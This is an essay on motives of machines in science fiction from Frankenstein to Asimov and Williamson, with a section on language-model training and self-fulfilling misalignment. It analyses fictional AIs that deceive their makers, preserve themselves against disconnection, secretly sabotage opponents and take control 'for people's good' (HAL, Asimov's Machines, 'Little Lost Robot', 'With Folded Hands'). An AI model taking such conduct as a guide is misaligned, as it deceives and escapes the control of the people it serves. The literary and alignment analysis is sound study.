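# Machine rebellion in science fiction from the 1920s to 2026, and what it means for training language models

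## Four motives for machines, and how to count them

People told stories about intelligent machines long before anyone could build one. In Homer's *Iliad*, the smith god Hephaestus has made golden attendants with minds and voices to serve him. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers rise against their makers. In the century since, novelists, screenwriters and journalists have imagined machines that want to be free, to be useful, to be loved or to finish their task. What have people imagined machines want, and has the mix of motives changed?

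The usual view is that most fictional machines want to overthrow us. In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) treats the machine uprising as the typical plot for stories in which AI outstrips human intelligence, and argues that mainstream science fiction has helped entrench the idea that technology either serves us or enslaves us. These stories are among the enormous quantities of human writing on which companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers suspect that models misbehave partly because their training text depicts AIs misbehaving, a hypothesis they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Testing these ideas requires finer categories than "good robot" and "bad robot".

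### The four motives

Most science fiction stories about machines follow one of four patterns. In rebellion, a machine turns against the people who made or own it, for reasons of its own. Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films, tries to exterminate humanity to preserve itself. In servility, a machine wants only to obey or serve, like the robot butlers of many magazine stories. In tragedy, the machine is wronged, or is destroyed by what its makers built it to be. In cooperation, a machine with aims of its own works with people as their partner. Mike, the computer in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), joins a lunar revolt this way, and the narrator regards it as his best friend.

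We categorize stories by the machine's motive rather than by how they end. We can learn little from an ending about what anyone thought a machine would want, because other pressures shape it. Hollywood films usually have to let the humans win, however implausible the victory. Heinlein has an explosion destroy Mike's personality late in the revolution, which conveniently spares the free Moon the problem of a computer with too much power. The number of deaths is no better a guide. In a 1990 survey of the genre, the Polish literary scholar Antoni Smuszkiewicz drew attention to stories in which robots endanger human lives without rebelling or breaking any rule their makers gave them.

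Tragedy fits the scheme least well because it describes what happens to the machine at least as much as what the machine wants. In these stories, the machine's motive usually comes from its makers' design or from mistreatment, and the harm follows from that motive.

### Three hard cases

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew. In Stanley Kubrick's film its reasons are ambiguous. The killing starts after HAL reads the lips of two astronauts discussing whether to disconnect it, so a viewer could reasonably classify the film as rebellion. Goode describes HAL as turning from a benign assistant into a murderous psychopath. Arthur C. Clarke's novel gives a different reason. HAL's general task is to relay information accurately, but its orders for this mission require it to hide the mission's purpose from the two men it works with.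 If the crew is dead, HAL no longer has to lie to them. On that account HAL has no quarrel with people, and the case is tragedy because conflicting instructions from its makers wreck it. The label therefore depends on whether the person classifying the story watched the film or read the book. The best rule is probably to use the motive given in the work itself, and to write "unclear" where it gives none.

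A slave robot's justified revolt still counts as rebellion, even though the word suggests guilt, because the definition requires only that the machine have its own reasons. Čapek's robots are the standard example; according to The Conversation's *AI slaves*, he consciously styled them as slaves pitted against human masters. A more recent example is Ava in the film *Ex Machina*, a robot whose inventor wrongs her by keeping her locked up. She turns on him and escapes, apparently leaving the man who helped her to die in the building. Her story is both rebellion and tragedy, and a count that records only the rebellion leaves out what the humans did wrong.

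The machine that rules people for their own good is harder to count. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four Machines run the world's economy. Small things have started to go wrong, such as a mine underproducing and a canal running late. Stephen Byerley, the world's chief executive, suspects sabotage by an anti-machine society whose members ignore the Machines' advice. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines already allow for disobedience when they calculate their advice, and that they are quietly causing the problems themselves so that their opponents lose factories and posts. The First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm, and because the Machines work for everyone, they apply it to humanity as a whole. Losing the Machines would harm humanity badly, so they protect themselves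 first. They will not explain any of this, because knowing it would hurt people's pride.

The Machines in this story preserve themselves, conceal their actions and control the economy because they wish to serve, so by motive the story belongs under servility. But they serve people's interests without obeying them. Calvin predicts that if Byerley tries to outlaw the society, he will find himself blocked at every turn. A reader who cares most about who holds power will want to call the result a takeover. Byerley's own reaction is "How horrible!" and Calvin's is "Perhaps how wonderful!" It makes sense to record motive and outcome in separate columns. The Machines would then be listed as servile in motive and dominant in outcome, along with the much nastier humanoids of Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), who protect people from harm to the point of lobotomy.

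Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* and sorted what they found differently, into four pairs of a human hope and its matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity; they hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant; they hope AI will gratify their desires but fear they will stop needing one another; and they hope for dominance but fear an uprising. These pairs are a good guide to what people want from machines, but they are less useful for classifying the machines' own motives, since HAL, Ava and Asimov's Machines could all fall under the fear of losing control.

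### One robot, two readings

Many works include more than one motive, and sometimes a single character has several. In "Little Lost Robot", another story in *I, Robot*, the robots at a research base keep dragging physicists out of harmless radiation because the First Law compels them to. The government secretly has a few robots built with a weakened law, which forbids harming people but does not require rescuing them. An irritated physicist swears at one of them and tells it to go lose itself. It hides among sixty-two normal robots of identical build and lies when Calvin questions all sixty-three.

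Peter Bogert, the company's mathematician, thinks the hidden robot is following an order, and admires its ingenuity. Calvin thinks it resents taking orders from creatures it considers inferior, and that obeying is turning into a need to outwit them. To find it, they drop a weight towards a seated man and deflect the weight at the last moment. All sixty-three robots leap forward to save him. Sixty-two are compelled to, while the hidden one could stay in its seat but jumps to blend in. Judged by behaviour alone, all of them would be classed under servility, and the two experts disagree about the hidden robot's motive.

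During this argument Bogert teases Calvin about "this Frankenstein Complex you're exhibiting". The SF Encyclopedia's *Robots* entry dates the term to this story's magazine publication in March 1947. The term means the expectation that a created being will turn on its creator. Asimov used it more loosely, and notes on technophobia from Aberystwyth University quote him defining it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". Later writers often apply it to the plot itself. For example, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* calls it a staple of AI fiction.

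The Frankenstein complex is a fear people have, which is different from rebellion, something a machine does in a story. In Eando Binder's "The Robot Aliens" (1935), the machines come in peace and frightened humans abuse them, so the story has the complex without the rebellion. The name is also a little unfair to Mary Shelley, because the creature in her novel becomes dangerous only after its maker rejects it. That makes *Frankenstein* at least as much a tragedy as a story of rebellion.

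### What a share is a share of

Asimov believed he was writing against the overwhelming majority of robot stories. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) quotes him on the stock plot of his youth, in which robots "were created and destroyed their creator", a "dull hundred-times-told tale". The SF Encyclopedia instead describes the early robot stories in the magazines as ambivalent, with sympathy for robots growing by the late 1930s. It finds little evidence of a Frankenstein complex in the robot stories of around 1940, when Asimov's first one appeared.

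Asimov and the encyclopedia's contributors could both be right. He was remembering the 1920s and named Frankenstein and Rossum, the stories everybody knew, while the contributors were listing what magazines printed. People can remember a genre mainly for a few famous rebellions even when most of its robots behave well.

The choice of counting unit can greatly change the answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a decade produces nine magazine stories and one film. Each story has one obedient robot, 5,000 words and 20,000 readers. The film has six killer machines, 10,000 words of dialogue and 50 million viewers, and it prompts a million words of reviews, plot summaries and argument.

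| What is counted | Share that is rebellion |
|---|---|
| Works | 10% |
| Machine characters | 40% |
| Words in the works themselves | 18% |
| Words in the works and the commentary | 96% |
| Readers and viewers | over 99% |

All of these figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. A historian studying what writers imagined would want the first or second, someone studying public fear would want the last, and someone studying a language model would want a count of words that includes commentary. Works with several motives also require a choice between allowing multiple labels per work, which makes the percentages sum to more than 100, and allowing only one, which hides somebody's judgement about which motive was the main one.

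Computational text analysis can cover many films, but subtitles record only what characters say aloud. An analysis of a dataset of over 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the Royal Society workshops, identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI. Peiro (2025) also applied computational text analysis to AI in films. Counting words in subtitles is likely to capture more about HAL, who talks a great deal, than about the Terminator, which hardly talks and whose killing leaves almost no trace in the dialogue.

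The count also depends on who chose the sample. The Royal Society limited its account to the English-speaking West, and reports that the figure people most often use to picture intelligent machines is the Terminator in the UK and Doraemon, a podgy and friendly blue robot cat, in Japan. *Scary Robots*, a survey of public responses to AI, likewise presents the Cave and Dihal scheme as a description of Anglophone Western narratives. For a Japanese project that Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues reported in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), researchers worked with critics and science fiction writers to pick 115 stories, partly for their intellectual diversity. A sample picked for variety is good for finding out what kinds of machine exist in fiction, but poor for finding out how common each kind is, because it over-represents the unusual. Scientists make another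 sort of selection when they write. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) examined 121 mentions of fictional robots and found that most were neutral or utopian.

Even a perfect sample of stories would not measure what people believe, because some films show machines rebelling only because rebellion sells. The Royal Society notes that storytelling favours conflict, since a perfect world makes a dull story, and that studios back films resembling earlier successes.

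### How a language model is trained

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers train the model on a large collection of text, mostly web pages, along with books, papers and computer code. At each position, the model gives some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. The training procedure changes the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The penalty is calculated the same way whether a passage is true or invented, and whether the writer meant it or was mocking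 it. A model has to learn how a character like HAL talks to predict his next line well, and how reviewers talk about HAL to predict a review of the film.

Midtraining is shorter. Developers keep training the model on the same kind of prediction, but with text they have selected, such as mathematics, long documents or material written for the purpose.

In post-training, the later stages of training, developers teach the model to act as an assistant and to solve tasks. They usually show it examples of good answers, then let it produce its own and reinforce the ones that score well with human raters, other models or automatic checks. After pretraining alone, a model can continue a text in the voice of a lawyer or of a spaceship computer that kills its crew. Post-training pushes it towards one character, a helpful AI. The pretraining data already contained a great deal of text about AIs, and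 experiments are needed to find out whether that text shapes the character.

That reading includes both the stories themselves (novels, scripts, fan fiction, subtitles) and discussion of them in reviews, encyclopedia entries, forum arguments, lectures and news reports. The discussion matters especially for films, because a text corpus contains no pictures and includes *The Terminator* only through the large amount of text people have transcribed from it or written about it. Goode observes that journalists still refer to the film frequently when they cover AI, some using Skynet as shorthand for the danger and others using it to deride people who take science fiction too seriously. Although these journalists disagree about the risk, they all mention Skynet alongside AI, and pretraining uses both kinds of coverage.

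## Revolts of artificial workers, 1818 to 1938

Artificial beings in fiction killed people for a century before anyone called them robots, and they did so for different reasons. The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) wants company. His maker abandons him and other people drive him away, so he asks Victor Frankenstein for a mate and promises to live far from people. Frankenstein starts making one, then tears it apart because he fears the pair would have children. The creature, who has already killed Frankenstein's young brother, goes on to murder his closest friend and his bride. In Herman Melville's "The Bell-Tower" (1855), a mechanical figure built to strike a bell strikes its inventor instead, because he is bending over the bell when the hour comes. Melville describes the figure as a slave that killed its lord by obeying him.

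Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, argues that machines evolve because people keep and improve the useful ones, a process that works like natural selection in animals. Butler expects machines to become the superior race, free of jealousy, greed and ambition. He thinks they will treat us about as well as we treat horses and dogs, since they will need us to build, feed and repair them. The machines in the letter have no grievance and show no aggression, but Butler calls for "war to the death" on every one of them, and adds that if this is already impossible, our servitude has begun. He developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people were persuaded by a similar argument to destroy their advanced machinery.

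In W. Grove's *The Wreck of a World* (1889), machines begin to reproduce and attack humanity, whereas Butler had imagined them succeeding humans peacefully. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899), an inventor beats his automaton at chess and it strangles him, apparently in rage at losing. But the automaton's painted face is calm and thoughtful, and the narrator is unsure of what he saw.

### What Čapek's robots are

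Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* made the created being a mass-produced worker. Its robots are made of flesh, although later productions dressed them in metal. An old physiologist named Rossum discovers a substance that behaves like living matter and spends ten years building a man to prove that God is unnecessary. The man lives for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer who doesn't care about God, goes through human anatomy and removes whatever does not help with work, since a worker who feels happy or plays the piano costs more. His factory has troughs that mix the paste for a thousand robots at a time, vats for livers and brains, and a mill that spins nerves. When the play opens, a robot costs $150 and replaces two and a half workmen, and the best ones last about twenty years.

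At the start of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots want nothing. Helena Glory, who has come on behalf of a Humanity League to liberate them, refuses to believe that the typist Sulla is a robot. The general manager, Harry Domin, orders another robot to take Sulla away and cut her open, and Sulla does not object. Occasionally a robot throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The staff call this "Robot's Cramp" and send the robot to the stamping mill. They consider it a manufacturing fault, but Helena thinks it is the soul.

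### Who gave them the capacity to revolt

Ten years later, Helena has married Domin and the robots have taken over the world's work. When American workers smashed robots, people gave the robots guns for self-defense, and governments then bought them as soldiers. Robot troops have killed 700,000 civilians in one occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. Women have stopped having children. Then the robots revolt and besiege the factory's managers in Helena's drawing room, where the managers argue about whose fault it is.

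Dr. Gall, the head of the experimental department, confesses that three years earlier he secretly altered a few hundred robots, chiefly by increasing their "irritability". Helena had asked him to give robots souls, hoping that if they were more like people, they would understand people and be unable to hate them. "Nobody can hate man more than man," Domin answers. Busman, the business manager, thinks Gall's experiment is irrelevant because there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the number of robots sold, which he says customers decided. Alquist, the builder, blames the whole group, himself included, for pursuing profit and progress.

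Čapek does not say who is right. The labour historian Tobias Higbie writes in *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (2012) that the cause of the rebellion is not particularly clear in the play. He describes the cramp as a side effect of the pain nerves that Gall gives the robots to stop them damaging themselves. But in the 1923 English text, the managers describe the cramp as an old problem while Gall is still developing the nerves. The robots therefore showed some kind of refusal before anyone tampered with them, and Gall may only have strengthened it.

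If Busman's ratio is right, hundreds of millions of unaltered robots took part in exterminating humanity, and nothing in the play suggests that most of them had ever wanted anything. The robots' manifesto is worded as a command, with detailed instructions for every robot to carry out on receipt. A few hundred leaders have their own reasons to revolt, but the rest may simply be obeying someone new, so even the best-known rebellion in the genre probably involves a great deal of servility.

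### What the robots say they want

Radius, one of Gall's altered robots, leads the revolt. Helena put him in the factory library so that he could read everything and show the world that robots are people's equals. Instead he smashes statues and refuses to work. He tells her that humans are weaker and less skilful than robots and do nothing but give orders. He wants no master, and when she offers to put him in charge of other robots, he replies, "I want to be master over people."

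The manifesto calls man a parasite and orders robots to kill all humans but preserve the factories, railways, mines and raw materials. It ends by ordering them back to work: "Work must not be stopped." The robots never ask for rest or for the wages Helena wanted for them. They spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do.

A year after the massacre, Alquist asks the robots why they killed everyone, and Radius answers, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history." The robots have dug a billion tons of coal and keep nine million spindles running day and night, and they have no room left for the goods. When Alquist asks whom it is all for, Radius says they thought it was for future generations. But robots are sterile, and Helena burned the only instructions for making them on the morning of the attack, hoping to close the factory so that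 people would have children again. Eight million robots have died since then, and the last will be gone within twenty years. They beg Alquist to rediscover how to make them and offer him the earth in return.

Two of Gall's robots, Primus and a young woman also called Helena, have fallen in love. Alquist tests them by threatening to dissect one, and each offers to die in the other's place. He lets them go and calls them Adam and Eve. Frankenstein destroyed the creature's mate to prevent a new race, but Alquist, the last human, is overjoyed to find one.

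The rebels in the 1923 English translation of *R.U.R.* are simpler than those in the Czech original. *The Phenomenology of Robots* (Kinyon, 1999) compares the original with the translation, which cuts a second robot leader, Damon, and gives some of his lines to Radius. In the original, Damon orders Alquist to experiment on living robots, and Alquist chooses Damon. Damon submits for the sake of the others, then cries out under the knife that he wants to live. The robots in the Czech text also feel remorse. They hear the voices of the people they killed, call them their fathers, and say that terror and pain have turned them from machines into souls.

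The translation also drops Alquist's closing speech, in which he recites God's command to humans in Genesis to multiply and rule over every living thing. Kinyon points out that the Czech verb for "rule" contains *pán*, "master", the word Radius used for what he wanted to be. The new couple may therefore start the cycle again. Čapek had doubts about the ending. According to Higbie, earlier drafts ended with the robots' triumph, and Čapek added the lovers because the logical conclusion made him despair.

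### Workers or slaves

Higbie found that reviewers split by class. Mainstream critics sided with the humans. John Corbin of the *New York Times* saw the robots as "mechanized" human beings, stunted by factory work and so dangerous to civilization. A reader in Brooklyn blamed reformers who build libraries for workers and make them want better things, which is roughly what happens to Radius in the play.

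Labour writers mostly sided with the robots. The electrical workers' union journal summarized the plot with some pleasure, describing how the robots rebelled, formed a union and ran the world for their own benefit. Rosa Knuuti, reviewing the play for the radical Industrial Workers of the World, wrote that the "people" whom the robots kill stand for the ruling class. The magazine *Labor Age* liked the warning to capitalism but thought Čapek had barely answered the hardest question, how workers are to rule once they have won.

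Slavery is the other obvious model, and Čapek's characters invite the comparison. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" some robots, Domin corrects her, saying that robots "are bought and sold". Near the end he admits that he dreamed of an aristocracy living off "millions of mechanical slaves". Kanta Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* compares *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels with the long history of slave revolts. Dihal argues that throughout history, people have lived in ease by handing their work to an exploited underclass. The ethical problem arises when people give a machine a mind as well as muscle power. If human slaves were right to rebel, an intelligent machine might be too.

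The journal Glass Bead also connects these plots to slavery, but through the slave owners' fears. It traces the "revolt of the robots" story, as told in *Frankenstein*, "The Bell-Tower" and the works of Butler and Čapek, to nineteenth-century fears of slave reprisals. The same events can therefore make a case for freeing slaves or express fear of what freed slaves would do. As the reviews of 1922 and 1923 showed, an audience's interpretation depends largely on whom it identifies with.

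The slavery reading explains the start of the revolt better than its aims. People own the robots, work them until they wear out and grind up the defective ones, and anyone able to resent this treatment would have good reason to rebel. But Radius asks to own people, not just to be free, and the robots go on to kill everyone, including people who never owned a robot. Kinyon explains this through the philosopher Hegel's account of masters and slaves, in which a master needs a living slave to recognize him as master, whereas Radius kills the only beings whose submission he wanted.

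She also connects Radius with Čapek's distrust of communism. He wrote in 1924 that communism's slogan was power rather than help. A reader can reasonably think the robots were right to revolt but did it monstrously. Čapek thought critics gave the robots too much attention. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes his reply to a public discussion of the play in London, in which he said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

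### Films in which people give the orders

The rebels in Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* are human, although the *New York Times* reviewer called the film an "R.U.R. idea" with something of *Frankenstein* in it when it opened in New York in 1927. Joh Fredersen, who rules the city, wants to discredit Maria, a young woman who preaches patience to the workers underground. He tells the inventor Rotwang to give his robot her face. Rotwang hates Fredersen for private reasons and uses the robot to ruin him. The false Maria urges the workers to smash the machines that keep the city running, and the damage floods their own homes. The robot's motive is servile, since it acts on men's orders, and the malice and grievance in the film belong to people.

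People also control the robots in two films of the 1930s. Both films are about who owns the machines, so the robots don't need minds. In the German *Der Herr der Welt* (*Master of the World*, 1934), a scientist wants robots to take over dangerous labour, but his assistant builds a fighting robot with a death ray and plans to rule the world. In the Soviet *Loss of Sensation* (1935), an engineer named Ripl invents giant robots, believing that an abundance of cheap goods will end capitalism, but the authorities use them against striking workers. The robots, which have the letters R.U.R. on their chests, crush Ripl, and the workers win by learning to control them.

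### The magazine robots and Asimov's complaint

In the early 1920s, the word "robot" stood for a worker whom industry had turned into a machine. Higbie shows that by the Depression it usually meant a metal machine that took a worker's job. Costumes changed too, and the BBC's 1938 television production of Čapek's play put his flesh-and-blood workers in angular metallic helmets. *The American Robot* (Abnet, 2020) describes gigantic metal men "rampaging" through pulp fiction magazines, films and stage shows, and notes that few of them symbolized workers.

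Westinghouse offered a tame version of the robot, building six mechanical men and women between 1927 and 1939 to promote its products. Newspapers made them famous as robots. One was a black-skinned rubber figure in overalls, which the company named Rastus after a minstrel character. In its act, an engineer shot an apple off its head with a beam of light, and it then bowed and swept the floor. Abnet reads the act as a promise that the rampaging robot would become a slave in the future.

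As a young reader, Isaac Asimov got tired of robots that destroyed their creators, and he later wrote obedient ones in reply. He was claiming both that the creation kills its maker and that it does so as a rebel. The best-known stories of the period support the first claim much better than the second.

| Work | Does the creation kill its maker? | Whose purpose does it act on? |
|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* (1818) | No, he falls ill while hunting it | Its own |
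| "The Bell-Tower" (1855) | Yes | Its maker's |
| "Moxon's Master" (1899) | Apparently | Its own, probably |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Yes, and almost everyone else | Its own, at least among the leaders |
| *Metropolis* (1927) | No | Its maker's |
| *Der Herr der Welt* (1934) | Yes | Its maker's |
| *Loss of Sensation* (1935) | Yes | The authorities' |

The creation causes its maker's death in five of the seven works, but it does so by turning against him only in *R.U.R.* and probably "Moxon's Master". These are famous works, though, and Asimov was complaining about magazine stories.

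The magazines printed stories with all four motives. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), an artificial brain builds huge metal bodies and attacks a city. In David H. Keller's "The Psychophonic Nurse" (1928), a robot looks after a baby as instructed. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines fight alien invaders alongside humanity. In John Wyndham's "The Lost Machine" (1932), a Martian robot stranded on Earth destroys itself out of loneliness. These four examples cannot show how common each motive was.

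Historians who have read more widely disagree with Asimov. The SF Encyclopedia calls the early magazine stories ambivalent. Abnet, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, says that the most common American robot story of the 1920s and 1930s showed white men regaining control of robots "who should be their slaves". That suggests Asimov was right that fictional robots often got out of hand but wrong about how the stories usually ended, because in Abnet's typical plot the master survives and regains control. Neither source gives a count, so the share of early pulp stories that featured rebellion is still uncertain.

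## Obedient robots and the trouble with obedience, 1938 to 1959

In *The Complete Robot* (1982), Asimov sorts the robot stories he read as a teenager into two classes. "Robot-as-Menace" stories, by far the larger class, had murderous, clanking robots and the moral that people should leave some knowledge alone. "Robot-as-Pathos" stories had lovable robots and cruel humans. He came to find the menace stories unbearably dull, but the pathos stories charmed him, especially two that reached the newsstands in late 1938.

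In Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", a robot repairman and a doctor improve a household robot and give her emotions. She learns about love from romantic serials and falls for Dave, the repairman, who runs away, comes back and marries her. She alters her face so that she seems to age with him. When he dies, she asks the doctor to dissolve her in acid and bury her beside her husband. Asimov admired her as "everything a loyal wife should be". But the story's sympathy for her is limited, because she never wants anything except Dave.

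Adam Link, the robot who narrates Eando Binder's "I, Robot", thinks more independently. A falling object kills his inventor, the housekeeper assumes Adam did it, and armed men hunt him. While hiding, he finds a copy of *Frankenstein*, which his inventor had kept from him, and understands what everyone expects him to do. Although he could fight his way out, he writes down what happened and prepares to switch himself off.

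Asimov's two classes describe how a reader feels about a robot, not what the robot wants. Both stories belong to the pathos class, but Helen's motive is servile, while Adam Link's story is a tragedy in which people condemn him for a rebellion he never attempts.

### Robots as products

Asimov began writing a pathos story of his own on June 10, 1939. "Robbie" is about a mute robot nursemaid and Gloria, the eight-year-old girl who loves him. Her mother distrusts Robbie because she believes he has no soul and could be thinking anything. Her father replies that Robbie was built to look after a child and "just can't help being faithful and loving and kind", which he says isn't true of a human nurse. The mother gets rid of Robbie anyway. Gloria is miserable until her father arranges a visit to the factory where Robbie now works. She runs toward him into the path of a tractor, and he pulls her out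 of the way.

According to a teacher's guide from Penguin Random House, Asimov had trouble selling the story. It came out in 1940 as "Strange Playfellow", a title he hated. When he collected his robot stories ten years later, he wanted to call the book *Mind and Iron*, but the publisher preferred *I, Robot*, which was Binder's title.

While writing "Robbie", Asimov began to think of robots as industrial products designed by matter-of-fact engineers. The engineers would include safety features, so the robots would not be menaces, and would build each robot for a particular job, so the robots need not involve pathos either. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, he defended the idea in 1964 by arguing that people put safeguards into everything they make, from stairs to steam engines, and would do the same with robots. A University of Michigan page on his books quotes his other reason,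 which was that as someone interested in science he resented the "purely faustian interpretation" of it.

Asimov believed this approach changed the robot stories of nearly every writer of serious science fiction. He was not a neutral judge, and he did not always follow the approach himself. In "Sally" (1953), self-driving cars with robot brains live on a farm for retired automobiles, and they kill a man who tries to steal them for their motors. Asimov admitted that his safety rules are absent from the story and that it has "more than a hint" of menace.

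### The Three Laws

The safety features became the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov first set out in full in "Runaround" (1942). He and John W. Campbell, who edited the leading science fiction magazine of the time, worked them out together, and EBSCO credits Campbell with deriving them from Asimov's earlier stories. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
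2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the other laws.

The order of the laws matters as much as their content. If obedience came before safety, an owner could order a robot to commit murder. If self-protection came before obedience, a robot would refuse the dangerous work that most buyers would want it for. The First Law also has two parts. A robot could satisfy the ban on injuring people by standing still, but the ban on letting them come to harm requires it to step in, even when nobody has asked.

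In "Runaround", Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan are reopening a mining station on Mercury. The equipment that shields them from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends their robot, Speedy, to a pool of selenium seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned. Donovan has plotted the robot's positions on a map, and the dots form a rough circle around the pool.

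When the men get within calling distance, Speedy staggers about, quotes Gilbert and Sullivan and invites them to play games. Powell works out why. In a robot's brain, each law produces an electrical "potential" whose strength depends on the circumstances. Speedy was expensive, so the manufacturer made his drive to protect himself unusually strong. His drive to obey was unusually weak because Donovan gave the order casually. Volcanic gas near the pool can corrode a robot's iron body, and the danger increases as he approaches.

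If the order pulls Speedy forward with a fixed strength *O*, and the danger pushes him back with a strength *D*(*r*) that grows as his distance *r* from the pool shrinks, he stops approaching where *D*(*r*) = *O*. He can't go closer or give up, so he circles the pool at that distance. The balance also scrambles his brain, which is why he seems drunk.

The men first try to raise *D*. They throw jars of oxalic acid near Speedy, and the heat turns it partly into carbon monoxide, one of the gases he is avoiding. He retreats but drifts back as the gas disperses, so changing the danger only changes the radius of his circle. Powell then walks out into sunlight that will soon kill him and calls for help. Because a human is now in danger, the First Law overrides the Second and Third Laws, and Speedy carries him to safety. Afterwards the men send Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium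 no matter what, and he is back in forty-two minutes.

The trouble comes from treating the laws as weights. If they were a strict ranking, even a casual order would outrank self-protection, and Speedy would have walked into the gas. Nobody in the story means any harm, but two people nearly die because a company protected its investment and a man saw no need to sound urgent about a routine errand.

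The station also has six older robots, which say "Yes, Master" and will not walk without a human rider. Powell explains that the makers built "good, healthy slave complexes" into them to reassure a public that wanted robots banned, but robots were banned on Earth anyway.

In other stories, robots behave well without being obedient or honest. In "Reason" (1941), a robot on a space station decides that humans are too feeble to have built him and starts a religion around the station's power source. He locks Powell and Donovan out of the control room, but then keeps an energy beam aimed at Earth so steadily that they leave him in charge. In "Galley Slave" (1957), a professor secretly orders a proofreading robot to ruin his book so that he can sue the robot's makers. The robot is ready to lie in court and take the blame, because losing the case would hurt the professor.

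Later readers have often treated the laws as a serious proposal. Osawa and colleagues note that robot charters at Chiba University in Japan and in South Korea refer to them. But they call the laws merely a narrative device, because most of the stories in *I, Robot* depend on behaviour that nobody could predict from the laws alone. Asimov himself wrote that the laws were just ambiguous enough to keep supplying him with plots.

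### Machines nobody can check

Nobody can inspect the Machines that run the world's economy in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Mathematicians designed a robot brain to help them design a more complicated one, and repeated this about ten times. When Stephen Byerley, the world's chief executive, asks for the Machines to be checked, the director of research tells him that no human could do this. When Byerley then has someone ask the Machine itself about a mistake in steel production, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

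People followed the Machines' advice because it was good, and gradually stopped doing anything else, without the Machines ever seizing power. The official who runs Asia's economy tells Byerley that his job is largely a sinecure. His counterpart in the tropics says his region does what the Machine tells it, but insists the Machine is only a labour-saving device the region could do without if it had to.

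Byerley objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Susan Calvin answers that it never had one, because economic forces, the weather and wars always decided what happened. She adds that the Machines may know people would be happier on farms, or in a rigid caste system, and if so will lead everyone there without telling them. But people can study a drought or a depression and plan for the next one, which won't adapt to defeat the plan. By Calvin's own account, the Machines adapt to defeat anyone who works against them.

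### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson made the case against perfect service in his story "With Folded Hands." Campbell's magazine, Astounding Science Fiction, published it in the July 1947 issue under the line "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!"

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town and owes the bank money. He finds a new shop run by small, black, beautifully made humanoids, with no human staff. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm." They offer every home a free trial, and anyone who wants the full service signs over all their property.

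The humanoids are polite throughout. Within days, they are serving at the drugstore, directing traffic and working as bank cashiers. Underhill's customers want refunds, the bank forecloses, and a humanoid drives the bulldozer that knocks down his shop. At home, his wife, Aurora, is delighted with the humanoid's cooking and what it has done with her hair. The humanoid rebuilds the house with sliding doors that only humanoids can open. When Underhill asks for door knobs so he can get into the bathroom by himself, it explains that human beings no longer need to open doors.

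Aurora has taken in a sick old lodger named Sledge, who tells Underhill that he invented the humanoids. As a young physicist on the planet Wing IV, he published a theory that others turned into a weapon, and the war that followed killed nearly everyone there. He lost faith in people and designed machines that no general or politician could misuse. One central brain controls every humanoid, and Sledge built it to prevent any human from changing the Prime Directive.

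Sledge was proud of the humanoids until a man crossed miles of radioactive mountains to shoot him. The humanoids seized the attacker and operated on his brain. The man woke up with a silly grin, remembering nothing of the attack, and whispered that he liked the humanoids. Sledge toured the planet to find out why anyone would hate them. They had banned most active sports as too dangerous, and science because laboratories could produce hazards. They rationed alcohol, supervised sex and kept anything that could be used for suicide out of reach. People sat idle because machines did everything better. When Sledge tried to amend the directive, the humanoids sent him away to protect it.

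Sledge and Underhill secretly build a device to destroy Wing IV from more than a hundred light-years away. It fails, and Sledge, who is seriously ill, has to accept the humanoids' help. Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* recounts that in the hospital, the humanoids say a brain tumour had made Sledge believe he was their creator. He is now quite content. On the way home, Underhill hurriedly assures the humanoid driving the car that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation, and he folds his hands on his knees because he has nothing left to do with them.

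The humanoids are servile throughout, and they still take over everything. *The Role of Science Fiction in Human-Robot Interaction* (İşler, 2018) discusses them alongside Čapek's robots as "Perfect Servants", although its category "Dominant Caretakers" would describe them equally well.

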